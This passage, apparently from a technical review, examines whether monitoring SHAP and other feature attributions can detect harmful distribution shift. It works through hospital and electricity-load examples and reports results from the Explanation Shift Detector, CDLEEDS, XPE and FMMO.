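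Steadiness and faithfulness can improve together. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over slightly altered copies of the input, which made them steadier and, in most cases, more faithful. They recommend moderate averaging, because too much pushes the result back towards a constant explanation. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and for a variant of LIME. For both, the Lipschitz ratio can't exceed the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the noise. The user can therefore halve the bound by doubling σ, without changing the model. This makes a low ratio hard to interpret unless the supplier also reports σ.

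Explanations that look alike can also differ in fidelity. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), "stability" means the probability that a prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected, which is closer to fidelity. In one of its examples, LIME and SHAP select largely the same parts of the input, so Jaccard overlap would rate the two explanations as similar, but their stability rates are very different.

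Good scores on both criteria do not guarantee that an explanation is accurate. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments in which explainers selected for high fidelity overlooked features known to matter. Sarpong and Commey review research which found that fidelity measures also conflict, so that the method ranked first on one is often ranked last on another.

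Before treating flat attributions as a sign that nothing is wrong, an analyst can at least rule out an explainer whose attributions would stay flat regardless. One check from the survey is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and recompute the attributions, which should change completely. Attributions from guided backpropagation, a once popular method for images, did not, so a monitor built on it could show a steady explanation for a model that had lost everything it had learned. Measuring fidelity on the new window as well as the reference data is also worthwhile, because an explainer that was accurate for last year's patients may not be accurate for this year's.

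## What theory says attributions can and cannot reveal

When the model, explainer and background data are fixed, an attribution depends only on the input, apart from any sampling noise. The distribution of attributions can therefore change only if the distribution of inputs changes. Attributions contain no information beyond the inputs and the model, but monitoring them may help by filtering out input changes that do not affect the model's calculations.

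A case's SHAP values also determine its prediction, because they add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. Mougan and colleagues point out that two cases with different predictions must therefore have different attributions. A change in the inputs may not change the attributions, and a change in the attributions may not change the predictions. But neither the attributions nor the predictions can change unless the inputs do. The model's accuracy also depends on the true outcomes, which aren't used to calculate the attributions or the predictions.

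### Four changes in the data

Mougan and colleagues work through several small examples using both mathematics and simulation. In one, the outcome is the product of two features, *X*₁·*X*₂, plus noise, and a third feature, *X*₃, is irrelevant. They trained a model of boosted decision trees and then added 1 to *X*₃ in the test cases. This changed the inputs but not the attributions, predictions or performance. In a hospital, *X*₃ might be a record number that jumps when a new computer system arrives. An attribution monitor would avoid the false alarm that a monitor tracking every input would raise.

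Another example changes only how two features vary together. The outcome is again *X*₁·*X*₂ plus noise. Suppose the model has learned the product exactly, and the features are independent in the background data and average zero. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected prediction at zero, and knowing both gives *x*₁*x*₂. The two features therefore split the product equally:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12 x_1x_2$$

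If the correlation between the features rises from 0 to 0.2, the average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1, even though each feature's own distribution stays the same. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 cases from each distribution and compared the samples with a standard test. They found no significant difference in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but they did find significant differences in the attributions (p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

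This result is less of an advantage than it seems, because a monitor that tracks only predictions would also detect the change. The prediction is *x*₁*x*₂, so its average rises from 0 to 0.2. The effect also requires a model in which the features interact. In a linear model with a fixed background, the attribution to *X*₁ is a constant times (*x*₁ − its average), regardless of *X*₂. A new correlation therefore leaves the distribution of each attribution unchanged and can be detected only by examining the two attributions together, as with the inputs. Mougan and colleagues give a linear example in which a single attribution changes, but they recompute the explainer with the new correlation, so the background is no longer fixed.

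Attributions have a clearer advantage over predictions when two changes cancel. Suppose *X*₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, *X*₂ is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the model correctly predicts their sum. If the features exchange ranges, the distribution of predictions stays the same. But the average attribution to *X*₁ rises from 0 to 1 and that to *X*₂ falls from 0 to −1, with the original data as the background. A monitor that tracks only each feature's share of the total absolute attribution would miss this change, because the average absolute attribution rises from 0.25 to 1 for both features and each share stays at one half.

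Concept shift has no effect on any of these quantities. Suppose a model has learned that the outcome is 2*X*₁ + *X*₂, and the rule then changes to *X*₁ + 2*X*₂. If the features are independent with a variance of 1 and equal averages, the model's mean squared error rises by 2, which is 40% of the outcome's variance. A change in the coefficients ten times as large would raise the error a hundred times as much. The attributions stay the same in both cases, as they did when the hospital opened its day unit.

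| Change | Inputs | Attributions | Predictions | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature moves | change | same | same | same |
| Two interacting features become correlated | change together | change | change | about the same |
| Two features move in opposite directions | change | change | same | same |
| The rule for the outcome changes | same | same | same | grow |

The attributions changed in two of these four cases, both harmless, and stayed the same in the only harmful one. The examples are artificial, and real shifts often change the inputs and the rule at the same time. An attribution monitor may then raise a useful alarm, but only because the inputs changed.

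Attributions that ignore unused features can also hide a real problem. A tree model cannot use a feature that never varied in its training data, however important it might be. Suppose the hospital's records include a field for exposure to toxic gas, which was "no" for every patient in the training data. After a chemical accident, it is "yes" for hundreds of patients. The model still ignores the field, so the field's attribution stays at zero while the model underestimates admissions. A simple check for values that never occurred in training would catch the change at once.

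### Retraining on new labels

Attributions can reflect a concept shift if the model has learned from the new outcomes. Mougan and colleagues show this by training two models on the same inputs, one to predict *X*₁²·*X*₂ and the other to predict *X*₁·*X*₂². Because *X*₁ and *X*₂ had the same distribution, the two sets of outcomes had similar distributions, as did the predictions. But the attributions differed because the two features had different roles in each model.

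The second model needed new labels, which would also have revealed the problem directly. In this example, each feature has a mean and variance of 1. If the first model had learned its rule exactly, its mean squared error on the new outcomes would be 8 before noise, or half the variance of those outcomes. As with loss attributions, the comparison is therefore not useful for early warning, but it can help diagnose which features have changed their role.

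Comparing attributions needs care even for diagnosis, because retraining can change them when the data have not shifted. If two features carry nearly the same information, the model may rely on the first after one training run and on the second after the next. An analyst can estimate this variation by retraining several times on samples of the old data. Separating changes in the model from changes in the inputs also helps. Explaining the old and new models on the same cases isolates the effect of retraining, and explaining one model on old and new cases isolates the effect of the inputs. If a team retrains every month and only plots each month's SHAP values, the plot combines both effects.

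### Performance without labels

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an analyst with complete knowledge of the old inputs and outcomes and of the new inputs. They prove that the analyst can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this knowledge also determines the new relation between inputs and outcomes. If two different relations fit everything the analyst knows, some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other. Without assumptions about the shift or the classifier, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data.

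The emergency department can serve as an example, with the same invented numbers. Originally, 32% of patients came by ambulance, and the hospital admitted 56% of them and 18% of the others. Suppose a model uses only means of arrival, assigns each patient the matching probability, and labels a patient a likely admission if that probability is above one half. Its accuracy is 74%. Then the share of ambulance patients rises to 40%, and nobody knows the new outcomes yet. For 200 new patients, the model's probabilities add up to about 66 expected admissions.

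| Assumption about the shift | Accuracy now | Actual admissions per 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 72% | 66 |
| Label shift | 70% | 100 |
| None | 0% to 100% | 0 to 200 |

The inputs are the same in every row, so the attributions are too. But the bed forecast is exactly right under covariate shift and 34 beds too low under label shift. Similarly, Garg and colleagues prove that, for two overlapping bell curves, any method that correctly estimates the error under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

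Estimating accuracy under covariate shift also requires old cases that resemble the new ones, because the analyst gives those cases more weight. In extreme events, there are often no such cases. As *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out, the covariate shift assumption does not constrain outcomes outside the range of the old data. A hospital that has never had a patient exposed to the gas can't learn how often to admit such patients by re-weighting its records.

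*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews proofs that, when data are limited, an algorithm that learns from labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones can, with high probability, produce a model that is wrong more than half the time. This can happen even when covariate shift holds and the old and new inputs are close by a standard measure.

A third possible assumption is that the model remains calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out as predicted. Decker and colleagues note that the model's confidence would then be enough to estimate its accuracy, but that calibration is particularly hard to maintain under distribution shift. In the label-shift row of the table, for example, the model still gives ambulance patients a 56% chance of admission when the true figure is 75%.

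Label-free estimates can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues developed a method that uses only the model's confidence. On old data, they find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the error rate. They then estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases below that threshold. Across a range of image and language datasets, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. They stress that it, like every such method, must fail for some shifts.

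In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) search all the models of a given type that fit the old data about as well as the deployed model for the one that disagrees with it most often on the new inputs. They raise an alarm if the disagreement is unusually large compared with that on old data. In practice, they approximate the search by sampling variants of a neural network's last layer.

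For an idealised version of the method, they prove that the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level when no equally good model disagrees with the one in use more on the new data than on the old. They count a shift as harmful if any such model does disagree more. This is a sign that the old data are no longer enough to determine which model is right, though the one in use may still be correct. With enough cases, the method detects harmful shifts if the *largest* possible disagreement has also grown. Otherwise, the detection rate may be no better than the false alarm rate, and a poor fit to the training data makes this failure more likely. Disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it can't reveal a pure concept shift.

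A few labels can replace some of these assumptions. According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), monitors that use no labels can guarantee their false alarm rate only under assumptions about calibration. The paper's method guarantees the rate without those assumptions by treating predictions as provisional labels for the new cases and correcting their bias with a small set of true labels.

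For rare outcomes, collecting even a few labels can take a lot of work. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study conformal sets that should reach the promised coverage for each outcome separately, not just on average. They prove that without limits on the type of shift, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot identify the right thresholds. A rule can still guarantee coverage by including more candidate answers, or in the extreme all of them, but then it is not much use.

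Their remedy is to label a sample of new cases. With two possible outcomes, a coverage target of 90% and overall confidence of 95%, their formula needs at least 42 labelled cases of each outcome to give a usable threshold. If one outcome makes up 1% of cases, an analyst who picks cases at random will have to label about 4,200 to find 42 of them.

None of these methods uses attributions. Re-weighting uses the inputs, and the others use the model's confidence, disagreement between models, or labels. Someone who claims that attributions track performance therefore needs to say which assumption connects the two, and why attributions do better under it than these more direct methods.

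### From an attribution to the model's behaviour

If an analyst finds after an alarm that the attribution to temperature has doubled, they cannot safely conclude that the model has become more sensitive to temperature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. When a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a linear method's attribution to a feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

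Suppose a model predicts electricity load from temperature alone, and its average prediction over the background is 120 megawatts. If it predicts 140 megawatts at 30°C, completeness requires an attribution of 20 megawatts, whether the predicted load rises, falls or stays level around 30°C. Conversely, another model could make the same predictions near 30°C but higher ones for cool days. Its average prediction would be higher, so its attribution at 30°C would be lower.

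The theorem generalises this. Suppose an analyst uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a given case, for example "flat" and "rising". Let specificity be the worst-case probability of choosing "flat" when that is correct, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of choosing "rising" when that is correct. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

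Random guessing achieves equality. The proof requires that the background include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a variety of simple behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are generally flexible enough.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study more typical models. They first examine a family of simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn at random from a normal distribution. At the point they examine, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope for more than a quarter of the curves. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive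 to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Simpler methods based on gradients or local approximations sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

There are several ways around the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods describe its behaviour correctly. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes in the input, and for larger ones the analyst can change the feature and run the model again. If a model's output can't change faster than its input, five random trials give a 92% chance of detecting that a change of up to 5% in one feature can raise the output by at least 1%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%.

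Attributions can still detect a shift despite the theorem, which concerns what one attribution reveals about an unknown model. A monitor compares many attributions from the same model, so if their distribution has changed, the distribution of the inputs has changed too. But a larger attribution for a feature doesn't show that the model would now respond more strongly to that feature. To find that out, the analyst has to vary the feature.

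### Equal scores for different reasons

Models that score alike can give different answers under distribution shift. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) compares models used for measurement to thermometers. Two thermometers can both pass the usual tests and still disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, in which case they can't both be trusted. Žliobaitė argues that the same can happen with learned models, because training minimizes error without determining how a model gets from its inputs to its answer. Good calibration and robustness don't rule this out.

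Attributions can sometimes reveal, before conditions change, that two equally accurate models rely on different inputs. Suppose that in the training data every day in May was 20°C with a load of 100 megawatts, and every day in July was 30°C with a load of 140. A model that uses only temperature and a model that uses only the month both predict these loads perfectly, and no further test on similar data can distinguish them. If a day in May then reaches 30°C and the load is 140, the temperature model predicts it correctly, while the month model predicts 100.

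Before the heatwave, SHAP with a background of ordinary May and July days assigns all the attribution to temperature in one model and to the month in the other. An engineer who knows that people run air conditioning because of the heat could then reject the month-based model. The accuracy score doesn't provide this information, which is the best theoretical reason to look at attributions.

During the heatwave, however, an attribution monitor would raise an alarm for the temperature model, which is right, and not for the calendar model, which is wrong. The calendar model does not use temperature, so its attributions on the hot day are the same as on any other day in May. The temperature model has an average prediction of 120, and its attribution goes from −20 on a normal May day to +20 on the hot day. Attributions help in this example if someone compares them with knowledge of the subject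 beforehand instead of waiting for them to change.

The data can't replace that knowledge. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a learner could rely on either of two features. No amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can settle which one is right, because the two possibilities differ only in the labels of the new cases. Similarly, if hot days occur only in July, the records can't show whether heat or the calendar drives the load.

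The attributions also depend on how SHAP fills in missing values. Averaging over the background data gives zero credit to a feature that the model ignores. Using only values that fit the known features would give the month and the temperature half the credit each in both models, because each reveals the other in the training data. This would hide the difference between the models. Mougan and colleagues compared the two approaches on US census data and found that the choice had practically no effect on their shift detector, but their features were not perfect substitutes for each other.

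An analyst could also find the problem without attributions, by training several models and comparing their predictions for a hot day in May. A gap of 40 megawatts would show that the data do not determine the prediction. Attributions also show why the predictions differ, which helps the analyst choose between the models.

Both example models rely on a single feature. If a model can instead use either of two signals, its attributions may shift from one to the other while its predictions remain correct. Szandala and Raczkowski identify this as the condition for a positive lead time.

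### A heatwave beyond the training data

Now suppose that the true load, in megawatts, depends on the temperature *T* in °C as follows:

$$\text{load}=100+4\cdot\max(0,\,T-20)$$

An analyst trains a tree model on days of up to 35°C. A decision tree sorts days into groups using thresholds such as 34.5°C and gives one prediction for each group. Every day above the highest threshold falls into the same group, so the prediction stays near 160 however hot it gets. Combining many trees does not change this.

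For comparison, the analyst fits a linear model to the days above 20°C, and this model extrapolates in a straight line beyond 35°C. The background for both models is a set of days between 20°C and 35°C that average 25°C, so the average prediction is 120. Temperature is the only feature, so its attribution is the prediction minus 120.

| Temperature | True load | Tree prediction | Tree error | Tree attribution | Linear prediction | Linear attribution |
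|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C | 156 | 156 | 0 | 36 | 156 | 36 |
| 35°C | 160 | 160 | 0 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| 38°C | 172 | 160 | 12 | 40 | 172 | 52 |
| 42°C | 188 | 160 | 28 | 40 | 188 | 68 |

Between 35°C and 42°C, the tree model's error grows from 0 to 28 megawatts, but its attribution doesn't change. The linear model stays correct, and its attribution rises by 28 megawatts. An analyst who took a changing attribution as a sign of failure would wrongly flag the linear model and miss the tree model's error.

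A monitor would compare the heatwave with ordinary weeks, not with a day at 35°C. If those weeks average 25°C, their average attribution is 0. A week at 34°C raises it to 36 megawatts, although the tree model is exactly right. A week at 42°C raises it only to 40 megawatts, although the model is wrong by 28 megawatts every day. Any threshold set more than 4 megawatts below the 42°C week's attribution would therefore flag both weeks. Checking whether the temperature exceeds 35°C, the highest value in the training data, would flag only the 42°C week.

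The attributions do contain some clues. Over a week in which temperatures vary between 36°C and 42°C, the tree model's attribution to temperature is 40 every day, and an analyst who checked its spread might notice that it had stopped varying. With temperature as the only feature, the predictions would stop varying too. If the model also used the day of the week and the time of day, its predictions would continue to vary, and the constant attribution to temperature could help to locate the problem.

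Even a clear sign of this kind would not show which model is right. Suppose every air conditioner is already running when the temperature reaches 35°C, so the true load also stays at 160 megawatts on hotter days. The tree model is then correct at 42°C and the linear model is 28 megawatts too high, but every prediction and attribution in the table remains the same. We can't tell from data on cooler days which possibility is true, but an engineer may know how much spare cooling capacity the region has.

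That engineer can test the model before the heatwave by entering temperatures from 30°C to 42°C. The tree model's prediction rises by about 4 megawatts per degree up to 35°C, then stays flat. If many of the region's air conditioners are not yet running at 35°C, this flat response is enough to reject the model for use in extreme heat, even without load data from a 42°C day.

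## Experiments with injected shifts

In an injected-shift experiment, a researcher takes test cases with known outcomes, alters them and runs the existing model on them. The researcher might add noise, simulate a camera fault or include people from a group missing from the training data. Because the researcher knows what changed and can calculate how much the model's performance fell, the experiment can test whether attributions can be used to detect the shift, and whether they change more when performance falls further.

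### Telling old attributions from new ones

The Explanation Shift Detector of Mougan and colleagues turns detection into a classification task:

1. Train the model on old data, but keep some old cases aside. Attributions for the training cases would be a poor reference, because the model may have fitted those cases too closely.
2. Compute the attributions for the old cases kept aside and for the new cases.
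3. Mark each case's list of attributions as "old" or "new". This requires no true outcomes.
4. Train a second model, the detector, on half of the lists to predict the mark.
5. Measure how well the detector separates old from new in the other half.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen new case a higher score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an earlier version of the paper, Mougan and colleagues take a value near 0.5 to mean that the features still interact with the model as before. Their detector is usually a logistic regression, which scores each case by a weighted sum of its attributions, so the weights indicate which features' attributions have changed.

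Mougan and colleagues run two tests, scoring each monitor by the correlation between its output and the strength of the shift. The first uses synthetic data with an outcome of *X*₁·*X*₂ + *X*₃. The model learns from data in which *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, and the correlation between them in the new data then rises in steps from 0 to 1. In the second test, the model predicts income from US data without using ethnicity as a feature, and the new data contain a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data.

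| What the monitor compares | Changed correlation | New group, logistic model | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with the Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, by Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Order of attributions, by NDCG | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
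| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, by Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The Wasserstein distance is how far values have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, one feature at a time.

In the synthetic test, the detector far outperforms the input monitors, but part of its advantage probably comes from the choice of classifier. Only the correlation changes, so, as before, testing one feature at a time detects nothing. A linear classifier on the raw inputs also fails, with an AUC of 0.5, because any weighted sum of the features is spread symmetrically around zero both before and after the change. It can detect the shift from the attributions to *X*₁ and *X*₂ because they contain the product of the two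 features, whose average changes. A classifier made of decision trees could learn to use that product from the raw inputs.

The attributions have a small advantage over the predictions because they separate the product from *X*₃, which has not changed, whereas a prediction mixes the two. If the model has learned the rule exactly, a correlation of 0.2 moves the average attribution to *X*₁ by 0.2 standard deviations and the average prediction by only 0.14. The gap would be wider in a model with many irrelevant sources of variation.

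The detector loses its advantage in the new-group test, scoring 0.98 against 0.99 for the simple input test, a difference that Mougan and colleagues call statistically insignificant. The distributions of the input features already reveal the new group, so an analyst who only wanted to detect the change in population would not need attributions.

NDCG did badly in both tests, although it also uses attributions. It stopped changing once the new group made up more than about 20% to 40% of the data. NDCG does not account for the size of the new attributions, so they can keep growing without affecting the score. A poor result for "attribution monitoring" may therefore be due to the summary score rather than the attributions.

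The scoring rule favors monitors whose readings rise in a straight line as the shift grows. A reading that rose steadily from 0.500 to 0.501 would score a perfect 1, while one that jumped to its maximum at the first small change would score much lower, even though it would make a better alarm. The table therefore gives little information about how small a shift each monitor can detect at a fixed rate of false alarms.

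A better argument for the detector is that its AUC depends on the model. Mougan and colleagues varied the complexity of the income model while keeping the shift the same. Decision trees with one or two levels showed almost no explanation shift, and the AUC rose as the models became more complex. An input monitor would have given the same result for all of them. But the AUC also depends on the detector. Across 42 pairings of models and detectors on the income data, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63, and changing the detector could move it as much as changing the model.

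In their third experiment, which uses natural differences, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then compared its attributions on that data with those for several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. California in 2018 was the hardest to distinguish from California in 2014, and Puerto Rico was the easiest, mainly because of place of birth. For a model that predicts long commutes, Kansas was the easiest to distinguish. The same difference in population can therefore matter a lot to one model and little to another. Ranking places by how much the attributions differ need not give the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy the model loses.

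Extreme events provide few cases, so a shift can be hard to detect. If the half of the data used for measurement has 1,000 old cases and 25 new ones, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.06 when nothing has shifted. An AUC of 0.62, near the top of the range in the income experiments, would be only two standard errors above chance.

### Streams in which the model keeps learning

The income models stayed fixed, but in a data stream, where cases arrive one after another, the model often updates itself as outcomes come in. Its attributions can then reflect concept shift, which makes them useful for detecting it. Haug and Zürn (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, trace this idea to Demšar and Bosnić, who argued in 2018 that an analyst could compute attributions at regular intervals and treat a large difference between them as a sign of concept drift.

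Repeatedly computing attributions for a fast stream takes too long, so Haug and Zürn instead track the difference between a case's prediction and the base value. If this difference changes, at least one of the case's SHAP values must have changed too. Their method, CDLEEDS, groups similar recent cases and follows the average difference in each group. It compares the earlier and later halves of a window of up to 200 cases and raises an alarm if a statistical test finds a significant change.

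CDLEEDS therefore detects changes in attributions without computing the attributions themselves. In tests on four streams, it reduced how often an analyst had to recompute a case's SHAP values by 56% to 96%, with small average errors. But as an alarm, it in effect monitors predictions within groups of similar cases, so it can't detect changes in attributions that cancel each other out. Detecting those changes is the clearest theoretical advantage of monitoring attributions instead of predictions.

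Haug and Zürn compared CDLEEDS with detectors that monitor the model's error rate, testing them all on eleven data streams. Two streams contained natural changes, three were synthetic, and they injected changes into the other six by shuffling the values of the most informative half of the features. They scored each method by averaging the share of known changes it detected and the share of its alarms that were correct. CDLEEDS scored 0.58, while two established error-rate detectors, ADWIN and ECDD, each scored 0.56. This difference is well within the variation between settings.

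ECDD raised its first alarm after a known change sooner than CDLEEDS on eight of the eleven streams. On one synthetic stream with gradual change, ECDD needed 328 cases and CDLEEDS needed 13,251. All the methods received outcomes immediately, which favours error-rate detectors such as ECDD. But a delay would also hurt CDLEEDS, because the model could not learn a new relation until the outcomes arrived.

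### Estimating which changes do damage

Detecting a shift does not establish whether the model's performance has worsened. Decker and colleagues address this with Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), a three-step method that attributes an estimated loss to the features that shifted.

XPE first pairs new cases with old ones by *optimal transport*, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. The matched old case serves as a likely version of the new case from before the shift, and XPE assigns its known outcome to the new case. XPE then computes Shapley values for the loss, but each feature takes either its new value or the matched case's old value, instead of being known or unknown.

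Suppose a faulty monitor in the emergency department halves every heart rate. An 85-year-old arrives with a recorded rate of 60, and XPE pairs this patient with an 83-year-old whose rate was 120 and whom the hospital admitted. With invented predictions, the calculation is:

| Age | Heart rate | Predicted chance of admission | Loss if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| old (83) | old (120) | 80% | 0.223 |
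| new (85) | old (120) | 82% | 0.198 |
| old (83) | new (60) | 48% | 0.734 |
| new (85) | new (60) | 50% | 0.693 |

The loss rises by 0.470. Averaging over the two orders of change, as before, attributes +0.503 of the rise to heart rate and −0.033 to age. The fault in the monitor accounts for all of the increase, and the small difference in age slightly offsets it.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the shift preserves labels. Decker and colleagues prove that an estimated loss between 0 and 1 is off by at most 2ε if the outcome probabilities differ by at most ε between a case's old and new versions. With ε = 0.05, a true error rate of 30% could be estimated as low as 20%. The assumption is reasonable for a dirty lens or a broken sensor, because the fault changes the measurement but not the patient's illness. It fails when the hospital opens its day unit, because similar patients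 then have different outcomes than before.

Transferring labels through an optimal pairing also fails under label shift. If the old and new samples are the same size, an optimal pairing can use every old case exactly once. The transferred labels then have the same share of admissions as the old data, even if a bad winter has raised the true share from 30% to 50%. This is a serious limit for extreme events, which often make the rare outcome more common.

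Decker and colleagues also propose a variant, XPPE, that replaces the loss with the model's uncertainty and so needs no transferred labels. XPPE cannot reveal a drop in performance when the model is confidently wrong.

### How well the estimates match real damage

To test these methods, Decker and colleagues trained small neural networks on four image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, scans of organs and chest X-rays. They simulated eight camera faults or changes in the scene, such as fog, noise and stray lines. After a method scored the pixels, they reset groups of pixels to their original values and recorded how much the true loss recovered. The *faithfulness* score is the correlation between this recovery and the importance the method gave to those pixels.

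They compared XPE with two simpler ideas. One takes the absolute difference between ordinary SHAP values for a new image and its old partner, which is close to what attribution monitors do. The other keeps the ordinary attributions but only for pixels whose distribution has shifted. Averaged over the eight changes, the scores were:

| Images | XPE | XPPE | Difference in attributions | Attributions of shifted pixels |
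|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Clothing | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Organs | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Outside the digits data, the plain difference never scored above 0.12 for any type of change. It does badly because an absolute difference has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a change that helps the model from one that harms it, and because it describes the prediction without reference to the outcome.

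The comparison favours XPE because the test measures the loss when some features have shifted and others have not, which is almost the same quantity that XPE estimates. The faults also preserved the labels, and the pairing transferred the correct label more than 85% of the time. The low scores show that a difference in attributions is a poor guide to which pixels cause the damage, but the total difference could still rise with the total loss, which is what a monitor would need.

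A second test gave less uniform results. Decker and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that each method ranked as most harmful, retrained the network and measured how much of the damage from the shift remained. With XPE, 20% remained for clothing and 37% for digits, but 96% for chest X-rays. With the plain attribution difference, the damage for digits more than doubled.

For sound, they trained a network only on male voices to recognise spoken digits, then tested it on groups with no women, half women and only women. As the proportion of women rose, XPE assigned a larger share of importance to the frequency bands that distinguish male from female voices. The two simpler methods showed no such pattern.

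The results for tabular data, the usual setting for attribution monitors, were much weaker. Using four datasets and two types of model, Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one randomly chosen column and filled the gaps with the column's average. They then correlated the importance assigned to that column in each case with the actual change in loss. XPE scored 0.43 in one of the eight combinations and between 0.03 and 0.12 in the other seven. Even a correlation of 0.12 explains less than 2% of the variation in the change in loss. Plain attribution differences ranged from −0.13 to 0.10. XPE or XPPE did best in every combination, but in most of them it was only slightly informative and the alternatives were not informative at all.

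### When rankings stay the same and performance falls

Zafar and colleagues tested the more common practice of comparing which features have the largest average attributions. Their framework, FMMO, combines TreeSHAP with several other monitors. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets: a US survey of household spending, the COMPAS records used to predict reoffending, crime data from US communities, German credit records, and a synthetic set.

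Zafar and colleagues then changed the test data in two ways. One added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other multiplied the features by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5 and also shifted them up or down, with the size of the shift chosen to make the models perform substantially worse. For the spending survey, they also ran a test without injected noise, training on data from 2017–2019 and testing on data from 2020.

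The table shows each model's own AUC, in percent, before and after the change. It also shows how many of the top ten TreeSHAP features stayed in the top ten and, in brackets, how many kept the same rank.

| Data and change | Random forest, AUC | Top ten kept (same place) | Boosted trees, AUC | Top ten kept (same place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, noise | 87.00 → 86.99 | 10 (8) | 85.43 → 85.28 | 10 (10) |
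| Spending, rescaling | 87.00 → 86.55 | 10 (2) | 85.43 → 79.47 | 8 (5) |
| Reoffending, noise | 70.80 → 70.55 | 10 (10) | 73.93 → 72.66 | 10 (10) |
| Reoffending, rescaling | 70.80 → 70.66 | 10 (4) | 73.93 → 70.99 | 9 (7) |
| Crime, noise | 90.16 → 89.20 | 10 (6) | 89.35 → 89.16 | 10 (8) |
| Crime, rescaling | 90.16 → 81.09 | 8 (1) | 89.35 → 81.40 | 6 (1) |
| Credit, noise | 75.70 → 75.70 | 10 (8) | 71.98 → 71.13 | 10 (8) |
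| Credit, rescaling | 75.70 → 72.98 | 8 (4) | 71.98 → 67.93 | 9 (1) |
| Synthetic, noise | 94.71 → 84.55 | 9 (9) | 95.95 → 83.97 | 9 (4) |
| Synthetic, rescaling | 94.71 → 90.79 | 6 (4) | 95.95 → 92.58 | 6 (2) |
| Spending, real 2020 data | 85.90 → 84.54 | 10 (8) | 85.55 → 82.90 | 10 (2) |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that TreeSHAP can be misleadingly stable while a model fails. On the four real datasets, however, Gaussian noise never lowered a model's performance by more than 1.3 points. The rankings changed little, as a useful monitor's should when performance is also mostly stable.

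The synthetic data support their conclusion much better. Noise lowered the random forest's performance by 10 points, yet nine of its ten most important features kept their rank. Rescaling lowered performance by only 4 points but replaced four of the ten. Judging the damage by the change in ranking would therefore put the two shifts in the wrong order. The boosted trees show the same reversal when the change is measured by which features stayed in the top ten.

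Across the 20 combinations with injected shifts, the rank correlation between the loss of AUC and the number of features that kept their place in the ranking is about −0.5. Bigger losses tended to go with bigger changes in ranking, but the relation is loose, and much of it comes from the rescaling, which was deliberately strong.

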